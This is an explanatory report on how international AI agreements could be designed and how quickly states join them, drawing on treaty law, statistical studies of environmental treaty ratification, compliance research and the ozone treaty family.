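# International agreements on AI: how linked treaties could be designed and how fast states join them

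## How international agreements are made, and what AI agreements would cover

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is an arrangement in which states accept common rules or aims for building, testing or using AI systems. Some are legally binding treaties, while others, such as most declarations, state what governments intend without legally binding them. Much of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because people could misuse them for cyberattacks or weapons and developers could lose control of them. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed recent proposals and found three common reasons for international action: the supply chain for AI hardware is global, the harms would cross borders, and competition between states could otherwise lead them to neglect safety.

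Governments could write one treaty or several linked ones, and could make each strict or loose. Those choices affect which states join, how soon they join, and whether they comply. AI agreements are few and recent, so most of the evidence comes from older treaties, especially those on the environment and nuclear weapons.

### The life of a treaty

Government delegates first negotiate the text of a treaty. They then adopt it, which fixes the wording but does not bind any state. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a conference called for this purpose adopts a text by a vote of two thirds of the states present, unless the same majority chooses another rule.

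Next, states can sign the treaty. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), a state that signs in the usual way signals that it intends to join later. It does not yet have to carry out the treaty's duties, but it must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. It accepts the duties when it ratifies the treaty by depositing a formal document with the treaty's keeper, often the UN Secretary-General. Between signing and ratifying, the government can win approval at home and pass any laws it needs. There is generally no deadline, so a state may ratify years after it signs. A state that did not sign can often accede, which has the same effect as ratification but takes a single step. Where the treaty allows it, some states also attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or alters a provision as it applies to them.

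Even then, a treaty does not bind the states that have ratified it until it enters into force. The conditions for this, called minimum participation rules, vary widely. The 1967 refugee protocol needed six states to join, and the Rome Statute of 1998, which created the International Criminal Court, needed sixty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs every state listed in its annex to ratify it, so any one of them can prevent it from entering into force. The 2006 agreement on tropical timber needed 12 producer governments with 60% of the producers' votes and 10 consumer governments with 60% of world imports, though a smaller group could bring it into force provisionally. The timber rule seems the most relevant to AI, because it weighs states by their share of the activity. Even an uncontroversial treaty can take years to enter into force. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention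 on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which codifies the general rules on treaties, opened for signature in May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980.

Parties can amend a treaty once it is in force, but they normally have to ratify the amendment as well. Depending on the treaty, an amendment may bind only the states that accept it or eventually bind all parties. Three quarters of the parties to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, must accept an amendment before it takes effect. This process would be too slow for AI. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who want technical thresholds for AI training revised as often as every couple of months.

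States can get around this problem by splitting an agreement into several treaties. A framework convention sets general aims, and later protocols add specific duties. According to the United Nations guide, this method makes treaties simpler and faster to conclude. States can also link these treaties. For example, a state joining the 1980 convention on certain conventional weapons must accept at least two of its protocols, but may choose which.

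A party can usually leave a treaty, either under its withdrawal clause or with the consent of all the other parties. Without such a clause or consent, the party must give at least 12 months' notice and show that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Unless its text provides otherwise, a treaty stays in force even if withdrawals leave it with fewer parties than it needed to take effect.

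### Declarations and other non-binding texts

A declaration usually skips most of these steps. Governments endorse it, often at a summit, and no parliament has to ratify it. Whether a document is a treaty depends on whether the parties meant to create legal duties, not on its title. For example, the 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong is a treaty, but the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment is not.

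*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) separates three properties of international agreements that can vary independently: obligation (whether a rule is legally binding), precision (how clearly it defines the conduct) and delegation (how much authority third parties have to interpret and apply it). The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was binding, but most of its substantive commitments were general. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act on European security was explicitly non-binding but moderately precise. A declaration on AI could therefore contain exactly the same limits as a treaty, but the two would differ in what other states could legally do about a government that ignored them.

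### Compute, evaluation and deployment

Proposals for AI agreements mostly concern one or more of three subjects, and the states that matter differ from one to the next.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run models, measured in chips or in operations (FLOP). Rules could apply to the making and sale of chips, to the data centres that house them, or to training runs above a set size. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed put the threshold for regulation between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risk.

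Very few firms make the hardware. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, ASML of the Netherlands alone builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them, and only three firms, two South Korean and one American, produce the high-bandwidth memory (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). Ownership of the finished chips is concentrated too. The research group Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

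The shares differ when capacity is counted by location. NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*, drawing on Epoch AI's data on chip clusters, puts about 75% of capacity in the United States, about 15% in China and under 5% in the EU. Part of the gap arises because the two datasets differ in coverage, but companies also use chips abroad. The Chinese firm ByteDance, for instance, has access to 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud partner. Any treaty that counts a state's compute will have to define it as either the chips on that state's soil or the chips its companies own.

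Rules on chips and rules on training would also fall on different firms. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute from cloud companies, and Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers. Rules covering only the biggest sites would not cover all AI compute either. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that just over 60 very large data centres, including three in China and some still under construction, represent about 27% of deployed compute.

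A state that accepts compute rules gives up some freedom to build and sell as it likes. If the rules include inspection, it also gives up secrecy about sites with commercial or military value. The United States and China would give up the most now, since they account for nearly all estimated frontier training compute, according to Poleg's August 2026 chart of Epoch AI's model database. Other states would mainly give up future options, which still matter to governments such as those of India and Japan that are backing their own AI infrastructure.

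Evaluation means testing models for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, deceiving people or helping someone acquire weapons. Developers hold the models and do much of the testing. Scholefield and colleagues list government AI safety institutes, or similar bodies, in the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. A state without one would have to trust other people's results. A state that agrees to evaluation mainly gives up control over information, because test results can expose company secrets and reveal to rivals how capable a national model is. If permission to sell a model depends on the results, the state also gives up some control over when it goes on sale.

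The tests are a weak point. Small changes in the wording of a question can shift a model's score considerably, and the UK institute has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Righetti, who argues that a model that cannot do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, but a model that can answer biology questions may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. It is therefore much easier to write a rule that requires testing than one that specifies what must follow from a given score.

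Deployment rules cover who may offer AI models, to whom and for what uses. Nearly every government has AI use to regulate. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, while the US and China together control 90% of the computing power, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*. A state that accepts deployment rules gives up some freedom to regulate its own market and to use AI in its police, welfare offices and, unless the treaty exempts them, armed forces. States where developers are based also risk losing export income.

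### What makes an agreement strict

Stringency, meaning how much an agreement demands, has several parts, and an agreement can be strict in one and loose in another. The AI examples below are invented.

| Part | Loose version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: how exactly the text defines the duty | Developers take "appropriate care" with large training runs | Developers report every run above 10²⁵ FLOP 30 days before it starts |
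| Required change: how far states must depart from what they would have done anyway | Leading developers test for some dangerous abilities, as they already do | No developer releases a frontier model until government testers have had it for 60 days |
| Monitoring: who checks, and how | Each state sends in a yearly report on its own data centres | International inspectors visit data centres and keep tamper-proof cameras there |
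| Enforcement: what a violation costs | Parties discuss the complaint at their next meeting | Parties stop selling AI chips to the violator |

Each part burdens a government in a different way. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, contrast the UN climate convention, whose main duties concern reporting and review, with the Kyoto Protocol, which gave a group of countries numerical emission targets. Precise duties leave a government less room to react to shocks. They also make it clear who benefits and who bears the burden, which can cause disputes before any state has joined. Outside monitoring makes it harder for a state to interpret the text in its own favour. Bernauer and colleagues expected precision, monitoring and enforcement all to discourage states from joining, but their statistics only partly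 confirmed this.

The more a treaty requires states to change their behavior, the stronger the enforcement it needs. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) show this with a simple model of tariffs in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* Two states each charge a 100% tariff when they do not cooperate. A treaty cuts both tariffs by the same amount, and if one state cheats, the other punishes it by returning to high tariffs for a number of periods. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from complying, so deterrence requires a longer punishment. In their example, the threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but by the same logic, an AI agreement that requires developers to give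 up a large advantage needs a heavier penalty than one that requires a yearly report.

### How fast states join

The three common measures of adoption speed are the time a treaty takes to enter into force, the yearly chance that a state that hasn't yet joined will ratify, and the share of relevant states or capacity that the agreement covers by a given date. The same treaty can be fast by one measure and slow by another.

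Two hypothetical treaties are each open to 190 states. A release treaty enters into force after 20 ratifications. Twenty states ratify it in the first year, twenty more in the second, and none after that. Together, these forty states hold 4% of the world's advanced computing capacity. A chip treaty enters into force once states with 80% of that capacity have ratified it. No state ratifies it until the end of the fourth year, when five states holding 92% of the capacity ratify together.

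| Measure | Release treaty | Chip treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Time to entry into force | 1 year | 4 years |
| Average yearly chance of ratifying, over four years | about 6% | under 1% |
| States covered after two years | 40 | 0 |
| States covered after four years | 40 | 5 |
| Capacity covered after two years | 4% | 0% |
| Capacity covered after four years | 4% | 92% |

The release treaty does better than the chip treaty on nearly every measure, but it has achieved almost nothing in governing the training of frontier models. If the aim is to protect people from harmful uses of AI in as many countries as possible, its forty states are a good start, while the chip treaty's five are too few.

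Time to entry into force is also flawed because it depends partly on how many ratifications the drafters chose to require. If the release treaty had required sixty, the same forty states would not have brought it into force. A non-binding declaration never enters into force, so only coverage allows a fair comparison between declarations and treaties.

For compute rules, the most telling measure is the share of the world's AI compute that a treaty covers, but that share depends on whether compute is counted by owner or by location. Suppose a treaty could enter into force only after states with 90% of the world's AI compute had joined. Chinese companies own about 5%, according to Epoch AI, so if compute were counted by owner, the treaty could enter into force without China. The location figures give China about 15%, which would make its membership necessary.

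### Why high compliance can mean little

One way to judge a treaty is by compliance, meaning whether the parties do what it requires. A group of scholars whom Downs and colleagues call the managerial school found that states mostly keep their commitments, with little enforcement. These scholars attribute most violations to ambiguous texts, limited administrative capacity, or social and economic changes beyond a government's control, and they recommend technical help and openness over punishment.

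Downs and colleagues agree that states mostly comply with treaties, but they dispute the lesson drawn from this. States choose which rules to accept and seldom spend years negotiating ones they expect to break, so a high compliance rate may show only that the rules required little of them. Downs and colleagues compare relying on that rate to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier pieces.

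A state's compliance with a treaty doesn't show how much the treaty changed its behavior. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, recounts that for most of their history, the whaling treaties set total quotas that roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch. Compliance was nearly perfect, but the quotas had little effect on whaling. Even the compliance record was partly false, as evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had systematically falsified its catch data. Raustiala adds that a state can also breach a treaty and still change its behavior substantially. A state that promises to halve its pollution but cuts it by 40% is in breach, yet it may have changed far more than a state that promised nothing new and kept its word.

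An agreement is better judged by how far it moved behaviour from what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe directly. Downs and colleagues suggest using either conditions at signing or the trend in the years before as a rough baseline. Both work better for tariffs than for AI. Developers change their testing practices quickly, so a duty that was demanding at signing can be routine by the time a treaty enters into force. A fixed compute threshold also becomes looser over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing power. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would then allow stronger models each year, so the risk could grow even if every party complied fully.

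## What studies of many treaties show about joining and complying

Treaties that demand more may attract fewer members, which scholars call the trade-off between depth and participation. If it holds for AI, governments have to choose between a strict agreement with few members and a loose one with many. Most of the statistical evidence comes from environmental treaties, because there are hundreds of them and many are open to every state.

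### Why strict treaties might attract fewer members

Putting wide support first can weaken a treaty, as happened with the Mediterranean Plan, an agreement against sea pollution. According to Downs and colleagues, quoted by Bernauer and colleagues, governments reached consensus by dropping every meaningful limit on dumping and leaving out enforcement, and pollution then increased.

Economists explain the reluctance to join strict treaties by free-riding. A state outside a climate treaty still benefits from the emission cuts that members pay for, so each state would prefer that others make the cuts. *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles* (Spilker and Koubi, 2016) cites a 1994 model by the economist Scott Barrett in which free-riding makes an environmental agreement with more than three members unstable. *The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022),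 a survey of research on why states ratify treaties, reports that in the classic models of this kind, a treaty can attract many members only if it demands little.

An invented example shows how free-riding works. Suppose each of ten identical states can adopt a safety rule. A state that adopts it loses 3.5 units, and all ten states, including the adopter, gain 1. No state adopts the rule alone, because it would lose 3.5 to gain 1. If four states adopt it together, each gains 4 and loses 3.5, a net gain of 0.5. A group of four is stable because if one state left, the other three would lose more than they gained by continuing, so they would stop, and the state that left would lose its net gain too.

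A group of five is not stable. Each member gains 1.5, but a member that leaves gains 4 without following the rule, because the remaining four still find it worthwhile to follow. Only four states end up joining, although each of the ten would gain 6.5 if all joined.

A minimum participation rule changes this calculation. If the treaty takes effect only when all ten states ratify, a state that stays out gets nothing and a state that joins gets 6.5. Theoretical models support such rules. According to Bellelli and colleagues, Leinaweaver studied 55 agreements and found that treaties with a participation threshold tended to attract more ratifications. But under such a rule a single state can block the treaty or hold out for better terms, as with the nuclear test ban.

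*A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* presents a model in which narrow, deep agreements last a long time while broad, shallow ones are short-lived. Membership in the model can also start small and grow over the years, so a low initial number does not always mean an agreement has failed.

### When members accept different duties

According to Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, the trade-off depends on the assumption that all members must follow the same policy, which does not fit many treaties. Suppose eleven states are ranked by how much pollution each would like to allow, from state 1, the strictest, to state 11, the loosest. Members vote on a single limit, and the median member gets its way. If only states 1 to 5 belong, the limit is the one that state 3 prefers. Each more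 reluctant state that joins loosens the limit for everyone, and once all eleven belong, it is the much looser one that state 6 prefers.

In Gilligan's own model, each member can have a different limit. One state proposes a list of members and a limit for each. If every invited state accepts, the treaty takes effect. If any refuses, the same state or another makes a new proposal. A reluctant state can then join on easy terms without loosening the limits on other members, and the treaty gains whatever restraint that state is willing to offer. The trade-off between breadth and depth therefore disappears, and a broader treaty can be deeper than a narrow one.

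The history of trade rules fits this model fairly well. The founders of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 trade treaty, invited many states and began with 23 members, about 60% of the market economies then. They excluded no state for being too protectionist, and India, one of the world's most protectionist states, joined in 1948. Gilligan accepts that the older argument still applies where members need a single policy, as with the European Union's single currency.

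AI agreements would contain some rules that must be the same for every state and others that could vary. A ban on publishing dangerous models has to be the same everywhere, because once a developer in one country puts a model online, people in every other country can download it. Compute rules could differ between members. States that make chips could accept export controls, states with large data centres could accept inspections, and the rest could report what they have.

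Gilligan also distinguishes benefits that members can keep to themselves from those they cannot. A state can charge treaty members a lower tariff than outsiders, but it cannot cut its pollution for members only. Protection from a dangerous AI model is like clean air, since it also reaches states that signed nothing. Access to advanced chips is more like a low tariff, because members can refuse to sell to outsiders. A treaty that offers both protection and chips gives states a reason to join that a pure safety treaty lacks.

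However, giving states different duties does not make them more willing to accept the heavy ones. Spilker and Koubi cite research showing that countries with emission targets under the Kyoto Protocol were less likely to ratify it than countries without them. The few states that would have the heaviest duties under a compute treaty are also the ones whose participation matters most.

Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that first agreements among groups of states involve a trade-off between having many members and having strict duties, because the states in a large group want different things. They don't expect this trade-off in follow-up agreements. If the same is true of AI, governments would lose fewer members by adding strict duties in a second treaty than by putting them in the first.

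### Ratifications of 211 environmental treaties

Bernauer and colleagues tested the trade-off on 211 environmental treaties open to every state. They recorded whether each treaty had features such as numerical targets or a procedure for settling disputes, and counted its ratifications by 2006, which ranged from 1 to 180. Their statistical model estimates how each feature changes the number of ratifications when the others stay the same, and accounts for the treaty's subject and how many years it had been open.

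| Feature of the treaty | Ratifications, compared with a treaty without it | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical targets | 30% fewer | Yes |
| Monitoring | 6% more | No |
| Enforcement | 6% more | No |
| Dispute settlement | 29% more | Yes |
| Assistance to all members | 79% more | Yes |
| Assistance to developing countries | 648% more | Yes |
| Its own secretariat | 34% fewer | Yes |

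The authors had expected a secretariat to attract states. They suggest that treaties with their own secretariats may be more ambitious. If so, recording which features a treaty has doesn't fully capture how strict it is.

In the model, the effects of treaty features multiply, so one feature can offset another. Numerical targets multiply the expected number of ratifications by 0.70, and assistance to developing countries multiplies it by 7.48. A treaty with both is expected to receive about five times as many ratifications as a treaty with neither.

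That result probably overstates the effect of assistance. As Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge, negotiators are most likely to offer assistance when a problem requires both rich and poor countries to join. Many of these treaties would have aimed at a large membership anyway. Assistance may still be one of the better tools available. Its effect was strongest among the poorest countries, as one would expect if the money and technology attracted them. For AI, the equivalent could be access to computing power or help with testing models, though neither would do much to persuade the United States or China.

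The evidence on numerical targets is also weaker than the table suggests. In an earlier draft of their study, Bernauer and colleagues found only a small, statistically insignificant effect. Leinaweaver's study of 55 agreements found the opposite: agreements with more precise targets tended to have more ratifications, perhaps because precision makes a commitment more credible.

The model is a poor guide to any single treaty. It predicts 118 ratifications for the 1992 UN climate convention, which had 170 in the study's data, and 56 for MARPOL, the main convention on pollution from ships, which had 26. Errors of this size are normal in such research, but they make these percentages unsuitable for forecasting the membership of an AI treaty.

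Bernauer and colleagues also concluded that combining targets, monitoring and enforcement in one treaty does not deter states, pointing to treaties such as the Kyoto Protocol that combine them and still have high predicted memberships. But all of these examples also offer assistance to developing countries, so they cannot show how states would respond to an equally strict treaty that offers nothing in return.

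### The yearly odds of ratification

A total taken in 2006 does not show how quickly states joined. Spilker and Koubi therefore followed 162 countries across 220 environmental treaties, year by year from 1950 to 2000. Each country-treaty pair stays in their data until the country ratifies, which gives about 538,000 observations. They called a treaty "hard" if it had at least two of three features: numerical targets, monitoring and enforcement, and dispute settlement.

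Hard treaties had about 24% lower odds of ratification in a given year. The absolute difference was only about 0.1 percentage points, because countries ratified in fewer than 1% of observations. But cutting a small yearly chance by a quarter lengthens the average wait by about a third.

Domestic rules had an effect of similar size. Countries that needed a simple majority in parliament were about as likely to ratify as those that did not need parliament's approval. A supermajority requirement, such as two thirds of the votes, lowered the odds by about a third. In a given year, a country with a simple-majority rule was more than twice as likely to ratify a soft treaty as a country with a supermajority rule was to ratify a hard one.

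Earlier ratifications by other countries had the largest effect. A country's yearly chance of ratifying was about 10 percentage points higher when the number of earlier ratifications was at the highest level in the data than when it was average. Ratifications within the same region had nearly as large an effect. Imitation or pressure may explain some of this, but a treaty that appeals to early members will often appeal to later ones for the same reasons. The figure therefore does not prove that persuading one state to ratify makes others more likely to do so.

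The two studies appear to disagree about monitoring. Bernauer and colleagues found no sign that it deters states, while Spilker and Koubi concluded that any one of the three hard features is enough to deter them. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how each team recorded the features.

Both studies list the same nine well-known treaties. Bernauer and colleagues recorded monitoring in eight of them. Spilker and Koubi, who treated monitoring and enforcement as a single feature, recorded it in only two, the Kyoto and Montreal protocols. The five treaties that count as hard all have numerical targets and dispute settlement. In these examples, the "hard" label is a good indicator of targets but a poor one of monitoring. The lower odds for hard treaties could therefore come mainly from targets, which Bernauer and colleagues also found to deter states.

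A third study, Koubi, Mohrenberg and Bernauer's *Ratification of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, supports this explanation. It also used yearly data, on 154 countries and 178 treaties from 1950 to 2011, but measured the features separately. Targets made ratification less likely, while dispute settlement made it more likely, as did monitoring and enforcement, which the study again treated as one feature. A government that intends to keep its promises may welcome monitoring because it gives some assurance that others will keep theirs.

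Koubi and colleagues focused mainly on the right of outside groups to attend the members' meetings. Treaties that gave this right to campaign groups, companies or other non-state bodies had a yearly chance of ratification about 3 percentage points higher. AI developers know far more about their models than most governments do, so governments would have practical reasons to give them a similar role in an AI treaty, though developers would also use it to argue for weaker rules.

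Yearly data also show a smaller effect from assistance. Spilker and Koubi find that assistance to all members raises the yearly odds of ratification by about 35%, and assistance to developing countries raises them by about 73%, far below the 648% in the study of totals. These yearly odds and the 648% figure measure different things. Spilker and Koubi also controlled for how many other countries had already ratified, which already reflects much of a treaty's appeal. The effect has the same direction in all three studies, and this is better evidence than any of the percentages.

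### How far these findings apply to AI

A treaty can contain a monitoring clause and still involve very little monitoring. Bernauer and colleagues concede that most of the monitoring and enforcement clauses in their data may be nominal. Their example of enforcement is the Kyoto Protocol's Subsidiary Body for Implementation, a standing committee that reviews progress but cannot punish anyone. They also count the UN climate convention as monitored, although its members mostly report on themselves. States' willingness to accept such clauses is weak evidence that they would allow inspectors into their data centres.

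Human rights treaties show more clearly how governments respond to monitoring they might find uncomfortable, because some of these treaties put the monitoring in a separate agreement. States that join the 1966 covenant on civil and political rights must send reports to a committee. Individuals can complain to that committee about a state only if the state has also joined an optional protocol, and roughly a third of the covenant's members have not. The sociologist Wade Cole, whose work Bernauer and colleagues cite, argues that states ratify treaties with monitoring only when they could comply easily.

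An optional inspection protocol for AI would probably run into the same problem. States with few large data centres could join with little burden, while the states that others most wanted to inspect could stay out. The protocol would still have some value, since refusals would be visible and states that refused could remain in the main treaty.

The data also leave out treaties that were too strict for governments to conclude. If negotiators weaken a text until most states can accept it, ratification data will make strict treaties look more popular than they are. Bernauer and colleagues reply that all treaties would then attract similar numbers of members, which they do not. But that shows only that negotiators are bad at predicting what states will ratify. Bernauer and colleagues themselves think they probably underestimate how much targets, and perhaps monitoring and enforcement, deter states.

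A state gains nothing by polluting more because its neighbour did, so members of an environmental treaty cannot usefully respond to cheating in kind. Spilker and Koubi think this is why a treaty's formal features matter so much in this field. They expect these features to have weaker effects in trade and finance, where members can respond in kind, and effects in human rights treaties similar to those in environmental ones.

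AI agreements fall between trade and environmental treaties. Members of a chip agreement could stop selling to a state that cheated, much as trading partners raise tariffs. A testing agreement offers no similar response, because members who released their own untested models would only add to the danger. The environmental evidence is therefore a better guide to agreements on testing than to agreements on chips.

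A larger problem in applying these studies to AI is that they count every state equally, however little computing power it has. Bernauer and colleagues repeated their analysis for the richest and the most populous countries separately and found similar patterns. But even the richest tenth of countries is a larger and more varied group than the few that make or own most advanced chips. With so few states, each government's particular interests matter more than averages.

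Bellelli and colleagues point out that all the studies they reviewed assume a state's decision on one treaty does not depend on its decision on another. That assumption is usually reasonable, but it leaves the most important gap in the evidence on linked agreements, which are meant to link those decisions. Membership of one agreement can be a condition of joining another, as membership of the climate convention is for the Kyoto Protocol. Two agreements can also compete, so that joining one rules out joining the other. Nobody has measured how either kind of tie changes the figures above.

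Some indirect evidence favours several smaller agreements. In *An empirical analysis of participation in international environmental agreements*, Bellelli, Scarpa and Aftab found that states were two and a half times more likely to ratify regional agreements than global ones. They conclude that smaller, connected regional agreements are preferable to large global treaties. However, neighbouring states often share a river or a sea and deal with each other on many other matters. The states that matter most for compute, which include the United States, China, Taiwan and the Netherlands, have no such common setting.

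### Delay between signature and ratification

Even a treaty that both sides want can wait years for ratification. *Delayed Ratification* (Haftel and Thompson 2011) examines 2,595 bilateral investment treaties, in which two states promise to protect each other's investors. These treaties are useful for studying delay because their texts are so similar. If one takes effect in six months and another in ten years, the delay is probably due to differences between the countries rather than how strict the treaty is.

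About half of the treaties took effect within two years of signature. Roughly a fifth were still not in force in 2007, including a 1960 treaty between France and Chad. Brazil had ratified none of the fourteen it signed in the 1990s.

Parliaments account for much of the difference in how quickly treaties take effect. When neither country needs a vote in the legislature, one model predicts that almost all treaties will take effect within five years. When one of them needs a majority in two chambers, only about half will. Treaties also took longer when more institutions, such as courts or regional governments, could block a policy.

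A second group of causes concerns how well governments can predict whether a partner will ratify. A government that expects its partner's parliament to reject a treaty may not sign it. In keeping with this, treaties took effect sooner when both countries had large economies, and so more capacity to study each other's politics. Democracies and countries with a good record of ratifying were also quicker, as were allies and pairs of states that voted alike at the United Nations.

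Most of this is discouraging for an AI treaty between the United States and China. They are not allies, and the American constitution requires two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. A government in this position may prefer an agreement that does not need ratification, though this makes the commitment weaker. Haftel and Thompson argue that ratification makes a commitment more credible by rooting it in domestic institutions. They also cite evidence that investment treaties increase investment once in force but have little or no effect when states have only signed them.

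A treaty with many parties gives leaders further reasons to delay. They may sign it to win praise while expecting other states to prevent it from taking effect. Some also hold back to bargain with states that have already ratified. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in 1997, entered into force only in 2005.

The Paris climate agreement was much faster. Governments adopted it in December 2015, and it entered into force in November 2016, after at least 55 countries with at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions had ratified it. The treaty is binding, but the emission cuts each country pledges under it are not. This combination probably sped up ratification, although a single case cannot show by how much.

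In *Legal Traditions and the Ratification of the Paris Agreement*, Fredriksson, Sharma and Wollscheid (2024) compared the speed of ratification in 175 countries. At any given time, countries with a common-law system were 71% more likely to ratify than countries with a civil-law system. Common law is the English tradition in which judges' decisions shape the law, while civil law relies on written codes. Their explanation is that common-law countries like flexible, non-binding duties, while civil-law countries prefer clear and binding ones.

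This could matter for AI, since Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands all have civil-law systems and important places in the chip supply chain. The explanation is uncertain, though. Haftel and Thompson found that investment treaties, which are binding, also took effect faster when one party was a common-law country, so common-law countries may just be quicker to ratify what they sign.

### Whether treaties change what members do

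A treaty's membership matters only if it affects how the members behave. The law scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes are the best-known members of the managerial school, which prefers help and openness to punishment as ways to get states to comply. According to Downs and colleagues, the Chayeses object to sanctions partly because they work mainly against weak countries and only major powers can impose them alone, which makes them look illegitimate. Another of their objections is that retaliation for a minor breach can start a long series of counter-measures. In the Chayeses' view, openness can deter cheating without sanctions, because a state has less to gain from cheating if it expects others to find out.

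Downs and colleagues think that deeper treaties need punishment, but they allow it to take a different form from the offence, as long as the violator loses at least as much as it gained. Under an AI agreement, a state that allowed a forbidden training run could lose access to new chips, and no other state would have to break the rules in response.

High compliance fits both views, so researchers have tried to estimate what a treaty's members would have done if they had not joined. One well-known attempt studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) charter. States that accept this article promise not to restrict payments for imports and other everyday international transactions. IMF members could choose when to accept it, so researchers could compare those that had with those that had not.

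Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, found that states that had accepted Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's agreement were less likely to restrict payments, even after allowing for their economic circumstances. She thought the likely reason was that breaking a public legal promise would damage a government's reputation. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, argued that the article mostly attracted governments that already intended to keep payments free. Because such intentions do not appear in economic data, Von Stein used a model in which unmeasured causes could affect both the decision to accept the article and later behaviour. In that model, little of the treaty's effect remained.

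Simmons and Hopkins replied in the same year. They matched states that had accepted the article with similar states that had not, and still found that acceptance made a difference. They also argued that a treaty can both attract willing states and hold them to their promises. Neither method settles the matter, because matching can account only for measured causes and von Stein's model depends on strong assumptions about unmeasured ones.

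An agreement on testing AI models would raise the same difficulty. The first states to join would probably be those that already test models, so their compliance afterwards would not show that the agreement had changed anything. The agreement could still help governments learn which others are willing to make the promise, but if it did only that, it would not change what unwilling states do.

The broadest review of treaty effects, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022), collected 224 studies from many fields and combined the results of the 82 higher-quality ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, security and other matters mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that showed potential to make treaties in these other fields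 more effective.

This gives Downs and colleagues some support against the managerial school, though many of the underlying studies share the problem that Simmons and von Stein disagreed about, which is that states that join a treaty may already be willing to comply. Bernauer and colleagues found that enforcement clauses do not deter states from joining, but this does not show that an AI treaty should always include them. Many of the clauses in their data probably had no real consequences for violators, and states may be less willing to accept clauses that do.

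Chip agreements are more likely than testing agreements to work like trade treaties, because members can withhold chips that a violator wants. Exporting states would have to be willing to lose sales each time they enforced the rules this way.

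## Ozone and European air pollution: loose conventions followed by stricter protocols

Statistics on hundreds of treaties mix different problems and groups of states. Linked treaties on one problem allow a closer comparison, because the same states can join a loose agreement, a strict one or both. Governments have built two such families of treaties, one to protect the ozone layer and the other to limit air pollution in Europe and North America. Each began with a framework convention that required little, and stricter protocols followed. Almost every state in the world eventually joined the strict ozone treaties, but about half of the air pollution convention's members stayed out of several of its protocols.

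### The ozone treaties

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs harmful ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its members to little more than research and cooperation. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its members to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level and later cut it by half.

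Five amendments followed. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2004), the London Amendment added ten more CFCs and two other chemicals, and created a fund for developing countries. The latest, the Kigali Amendment, covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many products. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases.

| Agreement | Adopted | In force | Condition for entry into force | Parties after 5 years | Parties after 10 years | Latest count |
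|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention | Mar 1985 | Sept 1988 | 20 ratifications | 62 | 149 | 198 |
| Montreal Protocol | Sept 1987 | Jan 1989 | 11 ratifications covering two thirds of 1986 consumption | 83 | 161 | 198 |
| London Amendment | June 1990 | Aug 1992 | 20 ratifications | 103 | 140 | 197 |
| Copenhagen Amendment | Nov 1992 | June 1994 | 20 ratifications | 73 | 142 | 197 |
| Montreal Amendment | Sept 1997 | Nov 1999 | 20 ratifications | 84 | 159 | 195 (2013) |
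| Beijing Amendment | Dec 1999 | Feb 2002 | 20 ratifications | 84 | 160 | 193 (2013) |
| Kigali Amendment | Oct 2016 | Jan 2019 | 20 ratifications | 127 | 176 | 176 |

Most of these counts use the ratification dates in the Ozone Secretariat's *Status of Ratification* (2013) and, for Kigali, its *Status of ratification, acceptance or approval of the Kigali Amendment* (2025). A few are for dates a month or two from the exact anniversary.

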